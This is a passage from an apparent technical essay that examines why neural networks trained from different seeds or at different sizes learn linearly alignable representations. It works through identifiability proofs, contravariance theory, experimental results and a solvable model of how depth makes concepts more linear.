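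The second premise is nearly a theorem. A wider network can copy a narrower one by giving its extra units outgoing weights of zero. A deeper residual network can copy a shallower one by having its extra blocks add nothing. The best function available to the larger network is therefore at least as good as the best one available to the smaller network.

However, this doesn't mean small networks must differ from each other. Two networks with the same architecture can express the same functions, so they share the same best substitute for the optimum. They will differ only if several substitutes are about equally good.

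Suppose a task has 100 independent features of equal variance, all equally useful, and a network has room for d of them. If each seed learns a random set of d features, a linear map from one seed to another has an average R² of d/100, which is 0.1 for d = 10, 0.5 for d = 50 and 1 for d = 100. In this case alignment rises with capacity, as the capacity argument predicts. But if some features are more useful than others, and every seed learns the most useful ones first, R² is 1 at every size. The prediction for seeds of the same architecture therefore depends on how many of the task's features are nearly equal in usefulness.

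### Whether training finds it

A larger network can contain a better solution that training never reaches. For example, the 66-layer plain network of Kornblith and colleagues was less accurate than their 18-layer one. Defenders can reply that Huh and colleagues require better optimisation as well as greater size, and that residual connections largely fix this problem.

A harder difficulty is that many sets of weights give the same output with different features. Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, study this in deep linear networks, which are stacks of layers without the nonlinear function. If W₁ and W₂ are the weights of two successive layers, then

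W₂W₁ = (W₂T)(T⁻¹W₁)

for any invertible matrix T. The output stays the same, but the features between the layers change from W₁x to T⁻¹W₁x. For almost every T, the dot products between inputs change too, so nearly all the best solutions are mismatched.

Ordinary training nevertheless leads to solutions with matching features. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes finite steps based on small random batches, which roughly has the effect of penalizing the squared size of the gradient. The smallest example is a network with output w₂w₁x, trained to predict x plus some noise. All pairs of weights with w₁w₂ = 1 are equally accurate, but the penalty is proportional to w₁² + w₂², which among these pairs is smallest when both weights are 1 or both are −1. Every seed therefore ends up with the feature x or −x.

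Ziyin and Chuang prove the general version, that under this penalty every layer of one such network matches every layer of another up to rotation and uniform rescaling, whatever their widths and depths. *Parameter Symmetry Potentially Unifies Deep Learning Theory* (2025) first gave the theorem, and also reports the predicted match between linear networks trained on differently transformed handwritten digits.

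This supports the third premise but weakens the capacity explanation. All the competing solutions compute the same function, so Ziyin and Chuang argue that neither capacity nor simplicity can explain which one the network learns. The network only has to be wide enough to express the target. Extra width beyond that has no effect, whereas the capacity explanation is usually taken to predict a steady trend.

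The theorem is also fragile, because the match can fail if training uses weight decay (a penalty on large weights), if it proceeds in infinitely small steps without noise, or if the networks receive different information. Weight decay disrupts the match less when both networks see the same inputs. In the simplified case that Ziyin and Chuang solve, layer i of a D-layer network then computes V^(i/D)x, up to a rotation, where V is the target map. Layer 10 of 20 and layer 50 of 100 both compute V^(1/2)x, so the networks match at equal relative depth, as the language models studied by Csordás and colleagues roughly did.

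The theorem explains a high CKA score, but not why a fitted linear map can align two layers. In a linear network, every layer is a linear function of the input, and if V is invertible, every layer must also preserve the whole input. A linear map between any two layers is then exact for all the solutions, including the ones that SGD avoids. Explaining linear alignability would require a version of the theorem for nonlinear networks, which does not yet exist.

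### When equal outputs force a linear relation

The fourth premise has an exact version that holds for the last layer before the output. A softmax classifier computes a score for each label y, called a logit, by taking the dot product of its last-layer features f(x) with that label's output weights g(y). It then turns the scores into probabilities:

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

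where the sum runs over all labels y′. Most language models have this form, with the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words) as labels.

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) give a short proof in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*. Suppose two classifiers, with features f and f* and output weights g and g*, assign matching probabilities to each label for every input.

1. Take any two labels, y and y₀. The ratio p(y | x)/p(y₀ | x) is the same in both classifiers, and the sum in the denominator cancels.
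2. Taking logarithms gives (g(y) − g(y₀))·f(x) = (g*(y) − g*(y₀))·f*(x).
3. If the features have M dimensions, repeat this for M pairs of labels and put the differences in output weights into the columns of two matrices, L and L*. Then Lᵀf(x) = L*ᵀf*(x) for every input x.
4. If L is invertible, f(x) = (L*L⁻¹)ᵀf*(x), which is a linear map. If L* is invertible too, the map works in both directions.

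An example with three labels and two features shows why. If the output weights are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), the first feature is log [p(2 | x)/p(1 | x)] and the second is log [p(3 | x)/p(1 | x)]. Any other classifier with the same probabilities must produce these two log-ratios as weighted sums of its own features.

The requirement that L be invertible is the diversity condition. If the output weights don't vary in some direction, the features can change in that direction without changing the probabilities. The condition requires at least M + 1 labels. The smallest version of GPT-2 has easily enough, with about 50,000 tokens and 768 features. A CIFAR-10 classifier with 512 units in its last layer has too few, because ten labels determine only nine combinations of the features. With the number of labels fixed, widening the last layer makes the condition harder to meet, but the capacity explanation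 requires the opposite. A defender could reply that weight decay discourages features that don't affect the output, so the features would vary little in most of the undetermined directions.

Roeder and colleagues also tested how close finite networks come to the exact result. They trained networks to match the top and bottom halves of CIFAR-10 images and compared pairs with different starting weights. The mean canonical correlation between the learned features rose as they widened the hidden layers from 64 to 8,192 units, and it also rose with the amount of data. The features always had 64 dimensions, so the effect of width on the chance level cannot explain the trend. But the larger networks may also have been better at the task, and the experiment did not hold performance constant.

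A second test compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. Features from the last layer were much more correlated between models than features from three earlier layers, as the theorem suggests.

### Why the proof stops at the last layer

Only weighted sums and the softmax come after the last layer, so any change to its features that doesn't affect the output probabilities must be one that weighted sums can undo. An earlier layer has nonlinear layers after it, and these can undo nonlinear changes. Suppose a unit in network A holds a quantity t, spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the corresponding unit in network B holds t³. If B's later layers compute the cube root, the two networks give identical outputs. Yet the best linear map from t to t³ has an R² of 0.84, and a more strongly nonlinear function would lower it further. Each additional layer between the features and the output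 gives the network more capacity to undo such changes.

Even without nonlinear functions, a network's output only loosely constrains its hidden features. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) derive all the optimal solutions of a two-layer linear network. In one example, the network links items to their places in a hierarchy, and they choose weights that arrange the items' hidden features in the shape of an elephant while keeping the output correct.

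This freedom affects CKA more than it affects linear maps. Each network's output is a linear function of its hidden features, so a linear map from one network's features can always recover the part of the other network's features that the task needs. It cannot recover irrelevant information that the first network discarded and the second kept.

Braun and colleagues also identify two conditions that would remove this freedom. Among the solutions with the smallest weights, hidden features are the same up to a rotation. Networks whose output survives small random changes to the weights must also have features that reflect the task. Neither good performance on new data nor robustness to input noise constrains the features in this way. The researchers found the same in simulations of nonlinear networks. The fourth premise therefore has a reasonable defense for hidden layers, but it relies on weight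 decay or noise in training because equal outputs alone aren't enough.

### Nearly equal outputs

Two real networks never have exactly the same output probabilities, so the fourth premise needs an approximate version. The natural measure of how far a distribution q is from a distribution p is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p log(p/q), which standard training reduces. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove that the KL divergence between two classifiers can be arbitrarily small while their last-layer features are far from linearly related.

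Their construction rearranges the classes. In a simple version, a classifier has two features and four labels. Each image's feature vector has length 1 and points exactly in its class's direction. The output weight vector for each label points in that same class direction and has length ρ. The classes are a quarter-turn apart around a circle, in the order cat, dog, truck, ship in network A and cat, truck, dog, ship in network B.

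No linear map turns A into B. A linear map always sends opposite points to opposite points, but trucks are exactly opposite cats in A and a quarter-turn from them in B. Adding a constant offset doesn't help if the classes are equally common. The best linear map explains half the variance.

The output probabilities still become almost identical as ρ grows. For a cat image, both networks give "cat" the score ρ. Network A scores "dog" at 0 and "truck" at −ρ, and network B swaps those two scores. When ρ is large, both labels have almost no probability in either network, so the swap barely affects the KL divergence.

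| Length of output weights, ρ | Probability of the correct label | KL divergence | R² between features | Root-mean-square logit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 0.987 | 0.033 | 0.5 | 7.1 |
| 10 | 0.9999 | 0.0005 | 0.5 | 14.1 |

Both networks classify every image correctly in all three rows. In Nielsen and colleagues' more extreme example, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 as the output weights grew, while the mean canonical correlation stayed near 0.001.

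A constructed counterexample need not resemble anything training produces, so Nielsen and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with only two features in the last layer. In one network, the trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in another they lay between the cars and the horses. The networks had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but a mean canonical correlation of only 0.55. This is evidence that similar performance is not enough for linear alignment. It isn't an instance of the theorem, because the KL divergence between the networks was about 1.1, which isn't small.

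Two features also leave unusually little room for four classes. With three features, the classes can sit at the corners of a regular tetrahedron, and a rotation or reflection can produce any reordering of the corners. A wider last layer would therefore remove this particular obstacle, which helps the capacity explanation. Language models have far more tokens than features, so they can't avoid the crowding this way.

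Nielsen and colleagues do find a distance that limits how linearly dissimilar two networks' features can be. It compares the log-probabilities that the networks assign to the labels, scaled by how much they vary, so it accounts for very unlikely labels. If this distance is at most ε, a measure of linear dissimilarity that runs from 0 to 1 is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of features. The bound is weak because, with 768 features, it is informative only if ε is below about 0.00065, and the two CIFAR-10 networks had a distance of about 1.55.

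The most relevant experiment for claim (a) used points in a plane, divided into classes by their angle. Nielsen and colleagues trained networks from 20 seeds at each of five widths from 16 to 256, with two features in the last layer, and kept only those with over 90% accuracy. As width increased, the networks' distributions became closer under the new distance and their features became more similar. The cutoff excludes failed networks but does not match accuracy across widths, because a narrow network at 91% and a wide one at 99% would both pass.

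A follow-up, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026), proves a simpler guarantee from d, the root-mean-square difference between two networks' logits. The mean canonical correlation is at least 1 − d²/(Mμ), where μ is the variance of one network's logits along the weakest of their M directions. The paper also shows that if no label's probability falls below some τ, d² is at most 4(log τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. But with 50,000 tokens, τ is at most 1/50,000, so the multiplier is more than 20 million.

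They then trained "student" networks to imitate a "teacher", either by reducing the KL divergence from the teacher's probabilities or by matching its logits.

| Dataset | What the student matched | Label accuracy | Mean canonical correlation with the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic points, 7 classes | Probabilities (KL) | 99.9% | 0.58 |
| Synthetic points, 7 classes | Logits | 99.9% | 0.999 |
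| CIFAR-100 | Probabilities (KL) | 48.0% | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-100 | Logits | 49.2% | 0.77 |
| Bird images, 33 classes | Probabilities (KL) | 93% | 0.42 |
| Bird images, 33 classes | Logits | 92% | 0.99 |

Within each pair of rows, accuracy is nearly the same but the linear match is very different. On the bird images, the KL students still matched poorly even with ten features instead of two. This is some evidence that capacity is not a sufficient cause, although ten features is very few. The result doesn't rule out that larger networks trained in the ordinary way agree more closely on unlikely labels, as the experiment on width suggests.

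### What could survive at matched accuracy

Suppose all four premises hold, and larger networks match because each is closer to the shared optimum. If two networks each lie within a distance ε of it, they are within 2ε of each other. This bound depends on distance from the optimum, not on width or depth, so comparing networks of equal accuracy should remove much of the effect of size. In the example with 100 equally useful features, equally accurate networks have learned the same number of features, so R² is the same at every size. This account predicts the strong correlation between accuracy and similarity in the networks of Morcos and colleagues.

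But accuracy is only a rough measure of distance from the optimum, so part of the effect could remain. Equally accurate networks can make different mistakes, so larger networks might agree more on individual inputs even at the same accuracy. For squared error, a network's average excess over the optimum is b² + v, where b is the error common to all seeds and v is the variance between seeds. The average squared difference between two seeds is 2v. If narrow and wide networks both have an excess error of 0.10, two narrow networks with v = 0.08 would differ by 0.16, and two wide networks with v = 0.02 would differ by 0.04. Wide networks stopped early might have a low v like this, because every seed would have failed to learn roughly the same things. But averaging over many units also reduces v, so finding a lower v in wide networks would not show that capacity caused it.

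Larger networks might also give better probabilities at the same accuracy. If the true probabilities of three labels are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, a network that outputs 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 is right as often as one that outputs the true values. The second is better calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. Two networks that both approach the true probabilities must also give similar probabilities to every label. Researchers could test this explanation by matching networks on cross-entropy loss, the usual training loss for classifiers, which exceeds its minimum by the KL divergence from the true probabilities. If the advantage of larger networks disappeared, better probabilities would be a likely explanation. If it remained, the probabilities of unlikely labels could still be responsible, since errors in them barely affect the KL divergence.

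Of these effects, only a bias towards simple solutions could remain if the networks computed exactly the same function, because it selects among different ways of computing it. The results of Braun and colleagues make this plausible for small weights and for robustness to noise in the weights. Huh and colleagues need the stronger claim that the bias grows with network size, which their experiments don't test. It would have to grow quickly enough to outweigh the greater number of ways a larger network can compute the same function. One could test this by varying weight decay and batch size in networks of a fixed size, measuring how much the linear match changes, and then checking whether the same settings have a larger effect in bigger networks.

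The evidence suggests that the capacity explanation partly holds for width. In the autoencoders of Lähner and Moeller, the linear match kept improving after reconstruction quality had almost levelled off. There is no comparable result for depth, and the capacity explanation gives little reason to expect one, because it treats depth and width alike, as two ways of enlarging the set of functions a network can fit. Using it to support claim (b) would require evidence that depth strengthens the bias towards simple solutions more than width does, and by enough to offset the extra freedom that later layers give hidden features.

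## Capacity relative to the data and the difficulty of the task

The capacity explanation predicts that larger networks match better. But a larger network has both more absolute capacity, which depends only on its architecture, and more spare capacity, which also depends on the task and the data. The block structure likewise depends on the architecture, the task and the data.

Spare capacity could also have the opposite effect and make networks trained from different seeds less alike. A network with capacity for only the features its task requires has to learn those features, but one with ten times the capacity can also learn others that don't hurt its performance, and these may differ between seeds.

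Proving this requires showing that extra capacity adds solutions that no linear map connects. Having more solutions isn't enough, because reordering the d units of a layer already gives d! solutions, all related by linear maps.

### The contravariance principle

Cao and Yamins (2024) made an argument of this kind while considering why image classifiers predict activity in the visual cortex. Under their contravariance principle, harder tasks have fewer solutions, and those solutions resemble each other more. They call one task harder than another if every solution to the first also solves the second. Many networks can tell two simple shapes apart on a grey background, but far fewer can sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories.

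By this definition, harder tasks have fewer solutions, but those solutions need not be more similar to each other. For example, if we remove the middle of a line segment, the remaining points are further apart on average. The principle therefore also assumes that harder tasks rule out the outlying solutions and leave a cluster.

The contravariance principle varies the task and keeps the size of the network fixed. If the task is fixed and the size varies, the same reasoning gives the argument about spare capacity, because a larger network can implement every solution a smaller one can, and more. Cao and Yamins accept this consequence and suggest that comparisons between models and brains will work best when the networks are just large enough for the task. The capacity hypothesis of Huh and colleagues implies the opposite, even though their multitask argument is similar to the contravariance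 principle.

### When matching layers have matching units

*Contravariance Theory* formalizes the principle as theorems. It compares preactivations, the weighted sums that units compute before applying the nonlinear function. Two layers are weakly aligned if an affine map (a linear map plus an offset) converts one network's preactivations into the other's on every input without losing information. They are strongly aligned if, counting duplicate units once, each unit in one network matches a unit in the other that has the same preactivation, apart from rescaling.

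The main result is that weak alignment at two successive layers can force strong alignment at the earlier one. Suppose a layer of network A has two units with preactivations u and v, and the same layer of network B has rotated versions of them, (u + v)/√2 and (u − v)/√2, so the two layers are weakly aligned. The next layer of A takes weighted sums of ReLU(u) and ReLU(v), which bend only where u = 0 or v = 0. Those in B bend where u = −v or u = v. An affine map can't move a bend, and one that loses no information can't remove it, so the next layers are not weakly aligned. For them to be weakly aligned, B's units would have to bend in the same places as A's, which would make their preactivations proportional.

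This argument applies only to units whose bend affects the task. *Contravariance Theory* calls a ReLU unit's axis "used" if its preactivation is positive for some inputs and negative for others, and the next layer gives its output some weight. (A unit that is always negative outputs zero, and one that is always positive is just linear.) Let m be the smallest number of used units in this layer with which a network of the given architecture can solve the task to a chosen loss, and let d be the layer's width. Then

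share of A's units with a partner in B ≥ m/d.

If the task requires 80 such units, the guarantee is 0.8 for a layer of 100 units and 0.08 for a layer of 1,000.

A weaker guarantee does not predict weaker alignment. The theorem guarantees a partner for every unit that network A uses, whereas m is only the minimum number the task requires. If network A uses 900 of a layer's 1,000 units, at least 900 have partners. More importantly, the theorem assumes that an affine map fits both layers exactly, so it can't show whether such a map fits wide layers better than narrow ones, the subject of claim (a).

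*Contravariance Theory* argues that m/d is probably moderate or high in real networks. Language models keep improving as their size, data and computation increase together, which suggests that the extra units are useful. The argument is weaker for small image datasets such as CIFAR-10, where Nguyen and colleagues gained little accuracy by widening a ResNet-38 beyond twice the standard width. Researchers could estimate m by forcing a layer through a bottleneck, by removing units, or by retraining with one layer restricted to fewer units.

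Surplus depth weakens the guarantee even more than surplus width, because m is defined for one layer at a time, with the others left free. Suppose a 19-layer ReLU network can solve the task and all its layers have the same width. A 20-layer network of that width can then solve it with any one of its layers passing its input along unchanged, if large constants keep every unit in that layer positive. That layer has no used units, and it could be any layer, so m is zero for all of them. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect a match in a network with a layer to spare, though deep networks may still match well.

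### Working back from the last layer

The proof by Roeder and colleagues covers only the last layer because later layers can undo nonlinear changes to earlier features. *Contravariance Theory* proves that this almost never happens in minimal networks, so alignment at the last layer implies alignment at the earlier ones.

The proof goes back one layer at a time. Each preactivation in the last layer being compared is a sum over the units of the layer before:

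b + v₁φ(g₁(x)) + … + v_dφ(g_d(x)),

where g_j(x) is the preactivation of unit j for input x, v_j is its outgoing weight, and φ is the ReLU or a smooth version of it called softplus, log(1 + eᵗ). If an affine map connects the last layers, the two networks provide two such sums for the same function. In a minimal layer, every unit leaves a mark on the function that no other unit in the layer shares or cancels. For a ReLU, the mark is a set of bends. Every bend in one sum must also appear in the other, which pairs up the units and makes the earlier layer strongly aligned. The same argument then applies to the layer before that.

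Two different layers can happen to compute the same function, but these exceptions form a set of measure zero, so weights drawn at random would never land on one. Trained weights aren't random, however, and *Contravariance Theory* leaves open whether training favours the exceptions. Training can reach sets of measure zero. For instance, linear networks trained from small starting weights tend towards low-rank weight matrices, whereas random matrices almost always have full rank.

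The theorem's minimality assumption matters most for the capacity explanation. A minimal layer has no duplicate, constant or ignored units, and no groups of units that cancel out. The theorem therefore supports the capacity argument's fourth premise, that networks computing the same function have linearly related features, but only for networks without such surplus units.

A version for approximate matches shows how the guarantee weakens with distance from the output. Let e² be the squared error of the match at the last layer, summed over units and averaged over inputs. Let L be the largest factor by which a mismatch can grow from one layer to the layer before it. At k layers back, the share of units with a partner of accuracy at least θ is at least

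1 − e²L²ᵏ / ((1 − θ)²d).

With θ = 0.9, d = 100, e² = 0.001 and L = 2, this guarantees partners for 99.6% of units one layer back, 74% four layers back and none five layers back. L = 2 is only an illustration, since nobody has calculated L for a standard architecture. But if L is greater than 1, the guarantee weakens quickly with each layer back, so it is weakest in the earliest layers, where Li and colleagues found the best matches between units. Those matches probably need a different explanation, such as the simplicity of early features.

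The theorem also extends to networks of unequal depth. The simplest extension pairs some layers of one network, in order, with layers of the other, and the same proof applies. A stronger result applies to two blocks of layers whose inputs and outputs are weakly aligned. A unit in the shallower block can then have its partner anywhere in a window of nearby layers in the deeper one, and two units from the same layer can have partners at different depths. This result also requires that no unit's computation is split among several units of the deeper network.

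This fits the "stretched" correspondence that Wolfram and Schein, and later Csordás and colleagues, found between language models. But it describes how a shallow network can match a deep one, so it doesn't settle claim (b).

### Features before and after the nonlinearity

The theorem builds on an observation by Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*. They trained copies of an AlexNet-like network from several seeds, replacing the ReLU with softplus followed by random noise to imitate neurons. They fitted linear regressions from a layer in one copy to the same layer in another, using 8,000 ImageNet images, and tested them on another 2,000.

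The copies predicted each other well at every layer before the nonlinearity, but only moderately after it, especially in the middle layers. The match recovered in the next layer's preactivations and dropped again after the next nonlinearity, a pattern Thobani and colleagues call "zippering".

The rotated units in the earlier example behave the same way. If u and v are independent and normally distributed, a linear map predicts B's preactivations from A's with an R² of 1. After the ReLU, the best linear map gives an R² of 0.82 for one of B's units and 0.57 for the other, even though both networks use the same two quantities.

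Thobani and colleagues tested this explanation by inverting the softplus, applying a fitted linear map and reapplying the softplus. This predicted the other network's activations much better than linear regression did. A seven-layer network trained on a million images did not do substantially better, so a more complicated nonlinear relation seems to explain little of the remaining mismatch.

The drop also shows that these networks are not strongly aligned. If every unit had a partner with the same preactivation, the pair would still agree after the softplus, and there would be no zippering. In line with this, a method that matches individual units made the worst predictions of those Thobani and colleagues tried. The theorem allows networks like these to be close to weakly aligned without being strongly aligned if the affine match is not exact, or if many of the units are unused or redundant,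 and both conditions are likely in real networks.

*Contravariance Theory* suggests that the match recovers because each layer contains variation specific to its seed, which the next layer's weights suppress. This is plausible, because an invertible change to a layer's features can't alter what they linearly predict, so the match can recover only if the weights nearly discard some directions. If the explanation is right, the seed-specific part of each layer's activity is of little use to the next layer. The experiment used one architecture of one size, however, so it can't show whether this part grows with spare capacity.

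Studies of size should therefore take features at the same point relative to the nonlinearity, which Lenc and Vedaldi and Li and colleagues did not. (The nonlinearity can also weaken concept directions within a single network, which matters for claim (c).)

### Harder tasks and wider recurrent networks

The best direct test of contravariance comes from Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*. They trained 3,400 recurrent networks on four tasks: remembering the latest signal on several channels, comparing two pulses separated by a delay, generating sine waves, and tracking a position from speed and direction. They stopped training each network soon after it reached a fixed error for its task, so the networks they compared performed about equally well on the training data.

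When Huang and colleagues made a task harder, for example by adding channels or lengthening the delay, networks trained from different seeds developed more similar dynamics. However, the networks' weights moved further apart, even after the best reordering of units. Contravariance predicts the similarity in dynamics, but difficulty may not be the only cause. Harder tasks also made networks change their features more during training, and in a separate experiment, stronger feature learning made dynamics more alike when the task was held fixed.

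The effect of width is more of a problem for the idea that surplus capacity causes variety. Huang and colleagues used µP to keep the strength of feature learning constant, and found that wider networks had more similar dynamics and weights on all four tasks. Wider networks also behaved more similarly when tested on longer sequences. The trend held for networks of 32 to 512 units even on a task that required remembering three bits, which takes eight stable states. Nearly all of a 512-unit network must be surplus for that task.

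This result depends on how the networks are trained. Without µP, widening a network tends to weaken feature learning, and Huang and colleagues warn that this can make dynamics less alike, because the random starting features differ between seeds. Penalties that push the recurrent weights towards low rank or sparsity also made networks more alike in dynamics, weights and behaviour. That both adding units and restricting connections had this effect suggests that the number of units matters less than what they learn in training.

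The experiment is limited evidence about claim (a), because its measure of dynamics doesn't test how well one network's features predict the other's. For each network, the measure fits a linear rule that predicts the next moment's activity from recent activity. It then compares the two rules after finding the rotation that best aligns them. When Huang and colleagues compared the representations with SVCCA, the effects of difficulty, feature learning, width and regularization did not follow the same pattern. The experiment is good evidence that extra units need not make solutions more varied, but only weak evidence that extra units improve a linear match. Averaging over more units could also explain the effect of width.

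### Noise and the amount of data

A network's spare capacity also depends on how many training examples it has and how noisy they are. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* studies both, starting with a case simple enough to solve exactly. Each input x has 200 random components, and its target is w·x plus noise. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the variance of the weights in w divided by the variance of the noise. Two linear networks, each with one hidden layer, learn from separate sets of n examples, with different inputs and noise.

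The alignment measure finds each test input's nearest neighbour in one network and records that neighbour's distance rank in the other. If the ranks are spread evenly, the networks are unrelated and the score is zero. The score rises as the ranks become more predictable. The measure can detect nonlinear relations, so in general it does not measure linear alignability.

In the solvable case, though, we can convert it into one. Each hidden layer reduces to a single weighted sum of the inputs. If α is n divided by the number of input components, the two networks' sums have a correlation of

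ρ = SNR / (SNR + 1/(α − 1)) when α > 1,

ρ = α·SNR / (SNR + 1/(1 − α)) when α < 1.

The best linear map between the hidden layers then has an R² of ρ², which gives the following values.

| Examples per input component, α | R² with SNR = 1 | R² with SNR = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.96 |

Alignment rises with the SNR at every α except α = 1, where it is zero. This is the interpolation threshold, the point at which the network can just fit its training set exactly. Fitting the noise as well takes large, erratic weights, which differ between the two networks because their noise differs. With more examples, the noise averages out. With somewhat fewer, many sets of weights fit the data exactly, and training from small weights leads to one with small weights.

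ReLU networks show a similar dip near their own threshold, though their alignment doesn't fall to zero. The paper also reports experiments on pairs of convolutional networks trained on separate parts of CIFAR-10, with some of the labels replaced at random. Pairs trained on fewer wrong labels were better aligned, and alignment was again lowest near the threshold.

If the same curve holds when the network grows and the dataset stays fixed, alignment would fall with size until the network can just fit its data, and then rise. When Entezari and colleagues averaged the weights of two networks, the loss barrier similarly rose with width before it fell. But the signal-to-noise study varied the number of examples, and its formula includes neither hidden width nor depth.

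The study also trained its networks on different data, unlike experiments that compare seeds. In the solvable case, two networks given the same examples would converge on the same weighted sum and match perfectly at any noise level. The CIFAR-10 pairs started from the same initial weights. The dip therefore shows how much different data can make networks differ, and it might not appear between networks trained on the same data from different seeds.

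*Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* also shows that better alignment doesn't always mean better generalisation (performance on new data). For α > 1, the error on new data is the noise variance times α/(α − 1), so it doesn't depend on signal strength. At α = 2 and the same noise level, networks with SNRs of 1 and 5 have equal errors, but their alignment R² values are 0.25 and 0.69, respectively. For very small α, the networks with the higher SNR are better aligned but have larger errors.

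Part of this separation comes from measuring error in absolute terms. At α = 2, the shared error is 100% of the targets' variance when the SNR is 1 but 33% when it is 5. The better-aligned networks also had lower error relative to that variance.

Another comparison avoids this problem by training a linear and a ReLU network on the same data. The linear network usually had the lower error, but the ReLU network's features predicted neighbours in the linear network better than the linear network's features predicted neighbours in the ReLU network. This is probably because the linear network's hidden layer reduces to one direction while the ReLU layer retains more. The comparison shows that a network with lower error doesn't necessarily have richer features, but it doesn't measure how well two networks of the same kind match.

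### How both arguments could hold

Both arguments could be right, but at different network sizes. In the earlier task with 100 equally useful features, each seed has room for d of them. Up to d = 100, a larger network learns more of the features and the match improves, as the capacity explanation predicts. Above that, the match depends on what the surplus units contain.

| Width, d | R² if surplus units are copies | R² if surplus units are specific to the seed |
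|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 200 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.1 |

Duplicate features do not worsen the fit of a linear map, which can divide the weight among the copies, but they can lower CKA substantially. If one network has ten copies of feature u and one of feature v, and the other has one of u and ten of v, linear maps in both directions are perfect but CKA is 0.20. A fall in CKA as networks grow could therefore come from harmless duplication.

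A linear map can't predict content that only one seed has. How much this lowers the score depends on how much the surplus units vary. The table's values are for surplus units that vary as much as the useful ones. If each had only 1% of a useful unit's variance, the pooled R² at a width of 1,000 would be 0.92. Weight decay should reduce the surplus units' variance in real networks by shrinking activity that doesn't help with the task.

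Surplus units could also be more samples from a distribution that all seeds share, as in Bordelon and Pehlevan's averaging theory. They would then be related to the other network's units without being copies, and the match could keep improving with width.

An experiment could distinguish these possibilities by training several seeds at each of many widths, from too narrow for the task to far wider than necessary. The networks should use the same data and µP, and reach the same loss where possible. Retraining with one layer restricted would give an estimate of m. Researchers would then fit linear maps before and after each nonlinearity, test them on new inputs and compare the scores with those of untrained networks. They would also need to separately score the part of each layer's activity that affects the next layer and the part that doesn't. The three possibilities predict different results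 once the width exceeds m.

| Content of surplus units | Independent directions in the layer | R² for the whole layer | R² for the part the next layer uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | Level off | Stays high | Stays high |
| Seed-specific content | Keep increasing | Falls | Stays high |
| Draws from a shared distribution | Keep increasing | Rises | Rises |

Repeating the experiment with fewer classes or fewer images would show whether matching depends on spare or absolute capacity. If spare capacity matters, layers with the same ratio of d to m should match equally well on easy and hard tasks, whereas if absolute capacity matters, layers of the same width should match equally well on both.

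Testing depth requires a different measure, because m can be zero in every layer of a network that has one more layer than it needs. Researchers could find the shallowest network that reaches the target loss at a given width, then measure how the match changes as they add layers.

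## Why depth might make concepts more linear

Claim (c) is that, within a single network, adding layers brings a concept closer to being one direction in the representation. *How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) gives the best argument for it, solving the training of a simple network exactly and deriving a formula for the effect of depth. The formula predicts that extra layers help only to a limited extent, and only when the training targets treat the concept more consistently than the inputs do.

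### Scoring a concept in two contexts

Suppose a network sees red and blue squares and circles. Average its representation over all the red squares, do the same for the red circles, and subtract the second average from the first. The result, u_red, is the direction of "shape" among red objects. The same subtraction for blue objects gives u_blue. The abstraction score is the cosine of the angle between the two:

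α = u_red·u_blue / (‖u_red‖ ‖u_blue‖).

At α = 1, changing the shape moves the representation in the same direction whatever the colour, which is the standard definition of a linearly represented concept. At α = 0, the directions for the two colours are perpendicular, and at α = −1 they are opposite.

The score α largely determines whether a probe fitted in one context works in another. Yang and colleagues show that a shape probe trained on red objects misclassifies about Φ(−dα/2) of blue ones, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and d is the distance between blue squares and blue circles divided by their spread along the probe. With d = 4, the error rate is 2% at α = 1 and 20% at α = 0.43.

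To find out what lowers the score, write the average representation of an object with shape s and colour c, each +1 or −1, as

m + s·a + c·b + sc·e.

The vector a is the signal mode, the part that changes with shape alone. The vector e is the interaction mode, which changes with the product of shape and colour, like the concept uv in the two-unit example. The colour part b cancels when we subtract circles from squares, so u_red = 2(a + e) and u_blue = 2(a − e). If a and e are perpendicular, then

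α = (1 − ν) / (1 + ν), where ν = ‖e‖² / ‖a‖².

The same calculation gives a ratio ν_x for the raw inputs and ν_y for the training targets. A network with one output for shape and another for colour has ν_y = 0. Yang and colleagues point out that ν_y may be substantial for a language model, because its next-word targets are not designed around a concept.

### The law for one hidden layer

Their basic network is linear, with one hidden layer and a penalty on large output weights. For each mode, let x and y be its squared strength in the inputs and the targets, and let λ be its squared strength in the hidden layer. If γ is the inverse of the penalty, λ changes during training at the rate

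dλ/dt = 2γxyλ / (1 + γλ)².

When λ is large, this is approximately 2xy/(γλ), so λ² grows in proportion to xy and λ in proportion to √(xy). The ratio of the interaction mode to the signal mode therefore settles at √(ν_xν_y), and the score at the end of training is

α = (1 − √(ν_xν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_xν_y)).

If ν_x = 0.5 and ν_y = 0.32, the inputs have a score of 0.33 and the targets 0.52. The product of ν_x and ν_y is 0.16, and its square root is 0.4, so the hidden layer ends with a score of 0.6/1.4, or about 0.43, which is between the input and target scores.

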